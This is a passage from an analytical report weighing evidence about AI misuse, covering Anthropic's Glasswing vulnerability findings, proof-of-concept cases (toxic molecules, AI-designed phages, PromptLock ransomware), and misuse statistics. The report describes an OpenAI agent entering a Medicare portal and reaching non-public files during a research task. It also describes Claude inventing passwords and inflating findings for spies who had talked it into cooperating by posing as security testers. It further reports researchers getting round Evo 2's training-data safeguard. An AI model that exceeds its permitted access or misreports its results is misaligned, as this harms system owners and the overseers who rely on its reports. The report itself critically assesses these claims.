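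Anthropic's May update partly answered Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The 89% agreement in April had led readers to expect a much higher share. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that software maintainers gave even lower ratings. Of the flaws rated by both, Mythos Preview had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

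Later evidence nevertheless supported the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws. Applying the reviewers' 62.4% rate to all 6,202 flaws the model had rated high or critical gives nearly 3,900 in open-source software alone. The claim was still a mild overclaim in April, because it was an extrapolation from 198 reports presented as a finding.

### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Finding a software flaw protects users only if someone then fixes it. By November 2026, critics were focusing on Anthropic's public ledger of the open-source flaws its models had found. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. It noted that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

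Maintainers had fixed 0.6% of all findings, but most of the findings had never reached them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers 4,866 flaws in addition to the 217 they fixed. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws they received, which is still very low.

Even 4% is probably an undercount. Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger listed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. It concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is only partly justified. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox outnumber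 all the fixes in the ledger.

Anthropic's totals are much larger than the ledger's and much harder to check. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had expanded the programme in June by inviting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the 129,000 flaws are presumably in partners' own software, where outsiders can't count the fixes.

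The ledger does support one of Anthropic's claims, that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic wrote in May that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how, in October, the company began sending reports that no human had reviewed to projects that opted in, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl had decided 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities, although Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's rate may describe reports that reviewers had already checked.

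### More recorded flaws, but how many more attacks?

Epoch AI counted the recorded flaws in software from 21 organisations and found that the number rose sharply in spring 2026. This rise alone doesn't show that attacks increased, because attackers exploit only some of the flaws that become public.

The number of exploited flaws can grow even if their share of all recorded flaws stays the same. For example, if attackers exploit 1.4% of recorded flaws every year and the number recorded doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. That increase wouldn't show that AI had doubled the number of attacks, because criminals may use one flaw against a single victim or against thousands, and the count can't be used to tell whether they used AI. Evidence that attackers use AI comes from other sources, such as Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign.

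VulnCheck traced only 442 of the year's recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, and attackers had exploited two of them. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic's published discoveries had helped criminals. The count may understate Mythos's effect, though, because flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own software may not be credited to Anthropic.

### From restricted model to paid product

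In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus observed that "the world has not ended" and described the company's strategy as "scare, hype, release". He had a point about timing, because Anthropic announced Mythos 5 less than three weeks after writing, on 22 May, that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class with better safeguards, so releasing one did not contradict its original warning. Two months without a disaster also proved little about Mythos Preview, because only selected organisations had been able to use it. The US government soon cut off access to Mythos 5, then allowed access again for a limited group of approved organisations.

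Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of complete attacks, it finished 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Other developers were catching up. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By the end of June, Axios had reported that a range of security tools already rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting critical flaws.

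In October, Anthropic gave security professionals who pass its checks access to its most capable models, now including Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with fewer blocks on hacking tasks. AISI's first result, three successes in ten, is outdated as a limit on what AI can do, because it came from an early version of a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

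## Laboratory demonstrations and the headlines about them

AISI could report three successes in ten attempts because it ran the same test ten times. Many of the best-known claims about AI misuse rest instead on a proof of concept, in which researchers need only one success to show that something is possible. But the researchers choose the target and the conditions, and they can set failures aside, so a success gives little idea of how often the method would work for anyone else. It also doesn't show whether less skilled people could repeat the work, what equipment and money they would need, or whether AI worked better than existing methods.

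A proof of concept is evidence that an AI can do something, but only weak evidence that it helps attackers do more than they could without it, and no evidence that criminals are using the technique. A headline about a proof of concept can be wrong about what the AI did, who was behind it or how new the result was.

### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise prepared for a conference of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Two of the four authors worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company whose software proposes new drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. They had the software look for toxic molecules instead, and it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours.

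Urbina and colleagues called the result "a computational proof". Nobody made any of the molecules, and software predicted their toxicity. Many had a higher predicted toxicity than VX, a nerve agent. A search for the highest predicted toxicity tends to collect the molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates most, so the molecules on the list were probably less toxic than predicted. The list still had some value because it included VX itself and other known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

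The same article reports that the exercise needed only some programming, public data and a 2015 Mac. The software, however, was the company's own. Fabio Urbina, the lead author, said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". This is good evidence that the exercise was easy for people who design drugs for a living, but much weaker evidence that it would be easy for anyone else. It doesn't show whether someone with the list could make the chemicals on it. Chemists knew of lethal agents before 2022, so a longer list adds little for an attacker who can't make the known ones.

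News reports changed the claim in small ways. ScienceAlert described the output as 40,000 "bioweapon chemicals", although nerve agents are chemical weapons, not biological ones. Urbina and colleagues had themselves written of "biochemical weapons", which probably added to the confusion. Blaze Media's *An AI designed to find new drugs created 40,000 potential chemical weapons* said that the AI had "invented 40,000 new potential chemical weapons", though some were decades old. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, from August 2022, quotes a description of the AI generating "many new and even more toxic compounds", which doesn't mention that the toxicity was only predicted. Even *AI in drug discovery*, a 2023 follow-up by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, says in its summary that an algorithm could "develop" VX and tens of thousands of variants of it, where "propose"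 would have been more accurate.

More than four years later, in September 2026, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition whose title means "The day AI gives rise to bioweapons", still put the 40,000 toxic molecules in its headline. It presented the molecules as toxic, not possibly toxic, and used them in an argument about biological weapons. Its summary adds that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. The figure came from a 2022 program on a seven-year-old computer, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do in 2026 and may overstate or understate it.

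These reports correctly identified the actor but overstated the capability, because proposing a molecule is not the same as making a weapon. Some also overstated the novelty.

### Sixteen viruses

The second case went further, because the researchers built what the AI had designed. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a September 2025 preprint by Samuel King and colleagues, reported 16 working viruses with complete genomes written by Evo. Evo is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

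All 16 are bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The Arc Institute, the research organisation that developed Evo with Stanford scientists, reports in *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) that the phages grew only in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* and one related strain, and not in six others. The researchers hope such phages could one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

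Much of the coverage in August 2026 left a different impression. The headlines included Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature*. Axios described the work as a possible first step toward a "nightmare scenario" of deadly pathogens that nobody could stop. *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* (McPhillips, 2026) used a phrase that many other outlets also chose. Some reports were more careful. According to InnovateBIO's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, the *New York Times* quickly noted that the viruses resembled a natural one that infects only bacteria.

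"From scratch" accurately describes one step, the writing of the genome. Brian Hie, one of the study's authors, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the team had wanted the model to write the whole genome in a single pass: "We didn't add anything." But people did a lot of work before and after that pass. The researchers chose a natural phage called ΦX174, one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology, as the template. Evo had already been trained on more than two million phage genomes, and they trained it further on 14,466 sequences from ΦX174's family. They filtered thousands of candidates and tested 285, of which 16 worked.

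In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (December 2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in phages, answers "Not really". Eukaryote compares the project to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it that poem's opening line and asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. If the chatbot produces something close to Coleridge's original, eukaryote writes, "you made an LLM that knows Rime of the Ancient Mariner".

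The researchers call the genomes new because of how much they differ from any known genome. Arc Institute reports that each has between 67 and 392 mutations that its nearest natural relative lacks. That is roughly 1% to 7% of ΦX174's 5,386-letter genome. The most distant design is 93% identical to a known phage, different enough to count as a new species under some definitions. Thirteen of the 16 contain mutations that appear in no known natural sequence. One also uses a protein from a distantly related phage, a swap that earlier engineers had tried without success.

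That last result is hard to explain as memorization. Some of this virus's genes overlap, so a single change can affect several proteins, and hundreds of random changes would probably be fatal. The unseen mutations are less impressive by themselves, since random changes would produce unseen mutations too, and some would be harmless.

The study needed a comparison with simpler methods, as two scientists with ties to biotechnology companies wrote within weeks of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of unpublished papers. They praised the laboratory work but said that without such a comparison, nobody could tell whether the AI had achieved a real advance. Of the 285 designs tested, 5.6% worked. The AI would have added almost nothing if a simple statistical method had produced equally distant genomes that worked 5% of the time, but its success rate would have been 56 times as high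 as the simple method's if only 0.1% of those genomes had worked.

The evidence on how novel the designs were is mixed. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* points out that Stanford scientists had heavily redesigned the same virus by hand in 2012, but argues that Evo produced genomes that people could not have worked out by reasoning. The published study also reports that a mixture of the designed phages overcame bacteria resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives did not, so the designs differed in function as well as sequence. However, *The World's First AI-Generated Virus* (Maini, 2026) quotes a separate analysis that credits the model's success largely to "staying close to previously observed sequences". Chan and colleagues describe a June 2026 study that similarly found that Evo 2, a later version of the model, produced working phages only within a narrow evolutionary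 neighbourhood.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as "new". These genomes did not exist before, so "new" is fair, but "from scratch" is not. The best short description may be "novel derivatives" of ΦX174, from the This Week in Evolution podcast episode *AI imagines viruses* (2026). The paper's title in *Science* no longer contains the word "novel".

The bigger errors were about how dangerous the work was. In *Going Viral*, Landymore relayed a warning that bad actors could "just as easily" use AI to produce new biological weapons. Nothing in the study supports "just as easily". A virus that threatens people would have to replicate in human cells, spread between people and get past their immune systems, and none of the study's 16 viruses was designed or tested for any of this. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which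 AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

Arc Institute erred in the other direction when it wrote that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" because its developers had left such viruses out of the training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later got around this safeguard in Evo 2 by training the model further, which gave it a modest ability to recognise immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus. That falls far short of designing a working virus, but "cannot" was too strong for a model that anyone can download and alter. The model also gave researchers imperfect control over what its phages infected. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, notes that 15 of the 16 also infected, more weakly, a strain that the researchers had not specified.

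### Ransomware from a university

In the third case, reporters described the technology fairly well but were wrong about its makers. On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced "PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware". Unlike ordinary ransomware, which carries all its code with it, PromptLock used a freely available language model to write parts of its code during the attack. In its release, ESET said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but also called the threat it represented "very real".

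Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues built PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware program, for a study called *Ransomware 3.0*. They uploaded it to VirusTotal, Google's site for checking files for malware, and ESET found it there, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Tom's Hardware attributed the program to hackers in the subheading of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*: "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

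On 3 September, ESET added a correction to its post. It wrote that the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but it still called the samples "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That is defensible if "case" means a program, but many readers would take it to mean an attack. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* corrected the earlier story but said ESET had announced a discovery "in the wild", meaning in use by criminals, which doesn't match ESET's release of 27 August.

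The university made the strongest claims about capability. One of its pages is titled *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says the prototype was meant to show that language models could carry out complete attacks on their own, with no coding knowledge needed. The claim that no coding knowledge is needed is about uplift, and a program built by computer security researchers cannot establish it. To test it, somebody would have to give the tool to people who can't code and compare them with similar people using the criminal kits already on sale.

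PromptLock also appears in a public database of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) states that nobody had deployed the program maliciously and that it had caused no actual harm. Anyone who measures the rise in AI crime by counting entries in such a database, without reading them, will include a university experiment in the total.

### Should anyone wait for criminals?

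People who publicise these demonstrations reasonably reply that a demonstration is an early warning, and that by the time criminals are using a technique, it is too late to start preparing.

The argument is strongest when defences are slow to build. Suppose criminals adopt a technique 12 months after researchers first demonstrate it, and an adequate defence takes 18 months to build. If defenders start work at the demonstration, people are exposed for six months, compared with 18 if defenders wait for the first attack. If the defence took 12 months or less to build, starting at the demonstration would prevent the exposure entirely.

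For ransomware, *T* may have been close to zero. The article that Infosecurity Magazine later updated to say PromptLock was academic also described an Anthropic report about a criminal who had used Claude to develop and distribute several ransomware variants. That criminal used AI to write the software beforehand, whereas PromptLock used it during the attack, so the report doesn't show that anyone had copied the prototype. But it does show that a criminal was using AI for ransomware, even though PromptLock itself was a research project.

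Waiting could do far more harm in biology, because the first attack might be a catastrophe. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in a commentary alongside the phage study that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it" does not, as The Next Web's *'The governance does not exist'* reports. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that scientists should be "very cautious" about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. Neither warning depends on the 16 phages being dangerous or very new. A design is likely to be harmless if it stays close to a harmless virus, but not if it stays close to a dangerous one.

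The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing for threats that never arrive. Philip Ball argues in The New World that someone who wanted to cause mass harm would usually find cruder, existing methods easier than designing an entirely new virus, though he also sees "no room for complacency". His argument is a reason to prefer defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI, such as screening DNA orders.

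An early warning also has to be accurate to be useful. A reader who believes that criminals built PromptLock will look for a gang that doesn't exist, and one who believes that AI has already made 40,000 weapons may conclude that prevention has failed. People can also worry about a result without exaggerating it. The blogger eukaryote thinks the phages are barely novel but still wants the research to stop "while we're ahead". An opinion article published by BMJ Group (2026) argues that scientists should continue such research and do it openly. The disagreement is about whether publishing this work helps defenders more than attackers, which none of the three demonstrations was designed to test.

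## Reports and statistics of misuse in the real world

Unlike laboratory demonstrations, reports of misuse can show that someone with a motive used AI against a real target and did damage. But most come from the companies whose models were misused, and outsiders can rarely check them. Statistics depend on someone deciding which cases involve AI, and mistakes in that decision made two of the most widely repeated figures of 2025 wrong.

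### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. The spies got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing defences.

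Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second, far too fast for someone typing instructions. But it did not explain what the percentage was a share of, so the figure is best read as a rough statement about who did the labour. In one sequence it published, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. If Anthropic had counted only decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the human share would have been much larger.

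Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security specialists were unimpressed. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray also wrote that AI's exact role was unclear, that Claude Code seemed to have worked more reliably for the spies than it usually does, and that few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available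 security-testing software.

The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems, because without them nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the campaign or find more victims. The low success rate matters less, because a spy may need to break into only one target, and nobody knows how many of the 30 the same group would have broken into without AI. The attackers' use of ordinary tools shows that Claude had not invented a new kind of attack, but it also suggests that other groups could copy the method.

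The report was good evidence that a state-backed group had used AI. Anthropic also wrote that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. That was a forecast, and the case did not show it to be true, because this group had plenty of resources and had built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude.

### What happened in 2026

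In 2026, it became harder to doubt that AI agents could do most of the work of a break-in. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for researchers, reported an attack by an "autonomous agent framework" that carried out many thousands of actions, according to Scientific American. The agent was OpenAI's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, said OpenAI had been testing the maximum hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

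Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

The two break-ins show that by mid-2026, AI agents could get into systems that real organisations relied on, without a person directing each step. This makes Anthropic's account of 2025 more believable but doesn't confirm the percentage Anthropic gave, because OpenAI's agents used different and newer models. Neither break-in was misuse, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI set out to harm Hugging Face or Medicare.

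Anthropic answered some of the critics' other objections in its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which includes indicators of compromise for several cases. One case concerns a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi two months before the report, so at least part of the account has outside support.

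Anthropic also described criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in an operation that lasted about 34 hours.

Anthropic concluded from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases show individuals and small groups using AI to attack many victims at once, which supports the forecast Anthropic made in 2025. They don't show what the same people would have managed without AI. Anthropic's report defined "uplift" as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", but Anthropic could observe only the harm with AI. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, so some of these thefts might have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly.

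### Five biology cases

The September report also contained five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but prevents others from checking its judgement.

| Subject | What Anthropic observed | What it inferred or left open |
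|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | A grant application for research on making the virus spread better and evade immunity, planned at a military institute | It inferred that the research had gone beyond a proposal |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages about how the virus adapts to mammals | It thought the group probably had physical access to the virus |
| Relatives of smallpox | A grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the knowledge could also serve someone who wanted to strengthen one |
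| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, with medicines as the stated goal | The same software could be used to design harmful molecules |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The researcher wanted vague descriptions in progress reports, for reasons Anthropic did not establish |

Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It saw the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses, not that Claude was about to enable a biological attack. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

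All five cases involved people getting around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. This is limited evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in one of those countries who wants to use Claude for harmless work also has to hide where they are. The request for vague descriptions is harder to explain as harmless. A lack of stated bad intent isn't reassuring, because, as Anthropic notes, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

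The amount of help also varied. The bird flu researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because its safeguards blocked such work on the stronger ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. Opus 5 contributed much more to the grant application on relatives of smallpox, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. That probably saved the applicant a lot of time, but Anthropic reported no experiment resulting from the proposal.

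Some news outlets kept these distinctions. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, CNN's McPhillips wrote that people had used the models in ways that "could support" developing biological weapons. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO referred to research that "could have led to" such weapons and quoted Anthropic's warning that its cases were not typical misuse.

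Other articles left out the uncertainty. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The text of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* did too, although it also quoted Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before its release, describing the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published report doesn't establish this, though Weber may have good reasons for his view.

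The word "blocked" in two of these headlines is also only partly right. Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but its safeguards did little to hinder the work on smallpox relatives, venoms and toxins before the bans, and the company that provided the chikungunya researchers' access was back within days.

### Las Vegas and the missing comparison

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, US Army special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just beforehand. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and that the hotel was almost undamaged. Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks.

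CPR News' *Colorado man who blew up Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used AI* (2025) quotes the Las Vegas sheriff, who called the explosion the first case he knew of in the United States in which "ChatGPT was utilized to help an individual build a particular device". TechSpot made the stronger claim that the chatbot was "instrumental in ensuring the explosion succeeded".

The police evidence clearly showed that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT the questions, but not that ChatGPT had been "instrumental". Fortune (2025) noted that the public knew what he had asked but not what ChatGPT had answered. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, said that the answers contained information already on the internet, along with warnings. Officials were also still unsure what had set off the explosion, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), so TechSpot could not have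 known whether anything ChatGPT said had enabled it.

Judging uplift requires knowing what Livelsberger would have done without a chatbot. He had years of military training and could have used a search engine. Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025) report in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* that a federal explosives official thought the attack less sophisticated than Livelsberger's experience would suggest. Livelsberger could probably have built the same device without AI. But ChatGPT may have saved him time, or made the plan seem easier and so made him more likely to go through with it. A single case can't settle this because there is no outcome without AI to compare it with.

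### The 80% ransomware figure

Statistics can cover thousands of attacks instead of one. The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, for example, was based on 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues reported that groups using AI were responsible for 2,272 of them, or 80.83%.

Besides counting every attack by these groups as AI-driven, the paper used the wrong denominator. It presents 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, but that is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups in its table of leading "AI-associated" groups. Eight of the ten, all except Play and Medusa, account for exactly 2,272 of those attacks. The famous percentage therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. Because all ten were selected for their links to AI, that percentage doesn't measure the use of AI in ransomware attacks in general.

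The evidence that these groups used AI was also thin. For several of them, the paper cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, but none of these mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025. For FunkSec, it cites a report by the security firm Check Point that does have AI in its title, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks, less than 3%.

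Two authors worked at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI system for managing cyber risk. The paper advises organisations to adopt AI for that purpose. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. These ties don't prove the figure wrong, but they gave readers a reason to look closely at the method, which few journalists seem to have done.

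The working paper is dated April 2025 and spread more widely that September. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implied that the researchers had examined the other 20% and found no AI in them. The exaggeration was already in the paper's own summary, where attacks by groups that use AI became "AI drives 80%".

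In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, including some that had stopped operating before the current wave of AI tools. MIT Sloan took the paper down by 31 October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the note that replaced it said only that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That aim is sensible, but it implies that the paper had not measured it. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its own website, but the article still warns that attackers regularly use AI.

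Claims that AI plays no part in ransomware can also go too far. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and others who respond to attacks agreed. Their experience is good evidence about how attackers get in, which is still mostly through stolen passwords and missing security checks, but weaker evidence about how attackers prepare. Someone cleaning up after an attack sees the malicious program but usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped write it. Two months before Beaumont's criticism, Anthropic had reported the criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, so some ransomware was made with AI's help, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

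### A million reports that were not what they seemed

The second misleading statistic came from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation to which technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The change from 2024 to 2025 looked like a 22-fold increase.

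The public first heard about the surge in July 2025, when the *New York Times* published "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", which reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The newspaper soon added a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed the main problem.

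Companies report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) on a standard form with a box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies about the form, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that they tick the box for different reasons. Some tick it because an image is AI-generated. Others tick it because a user asked a chatbot for illegal material, or because the company found an existing image in the data it was collecting to train a model.

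In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that all of Amazon's reports came from scans of training data. The scans compared files with a database of known abuse images, and none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports from early 2025 therefore did not involve anyone using AI to make such images. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty called Amazon's volume "an outlier", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

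Even that correction left most readers with the wrong idea, because it suggested that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of real abuse images. In April, Amazon (2026) told a US senator that staff had since reviewed all 1,098,047 of its detections from 2025 and confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6% were false alarms, which Amazon retracted. It had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches. That makes sense for cleaning training data, where wrongly deleting a harmless picture matters little, but much less sense for reports to an organisation that has to pass on evidence of crimes.

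Some critics then overcorrected. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase and that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". McNulty had encouraged this view by telling Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the reports from sources other than Amazon.

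| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools to alter abuse files, without written prompts | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | More than 133,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | More than 12,000 |
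| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as using AI for grooming | About 3,000 |

About 185,000 of these reports, around an eighth of the headline figure of 1.5 million, describe people misusing AI or possessing what it produced. That is still nearly three times the total for all AI-related reports in 2024, which probably included many from Amazon's scans. So reported misuse very likely grew a great deal. NCMEC hasn't published a matching breakdown for 2024, so outsiders can't calculate how much any one category grew.

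The July 2025 headline may still have been right that such images were spreading, but the number it was based on was not evidence of that. A report can also contain one file or many. Companies may submit more reports because they search harder, just as the count of known software flaws rises when people spend more on looking for them.

### Fraud losses

In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. People often repeat the $40 billion as a forecast of losses from deepfakes, the fake voices and videos that AI can produce. But Deloitte's 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion in losses that the FBI's complaint centre recorded that year from internet crime of every kind, so Deloitte was presumably counting fraud in general, not only fraud that involved AI.

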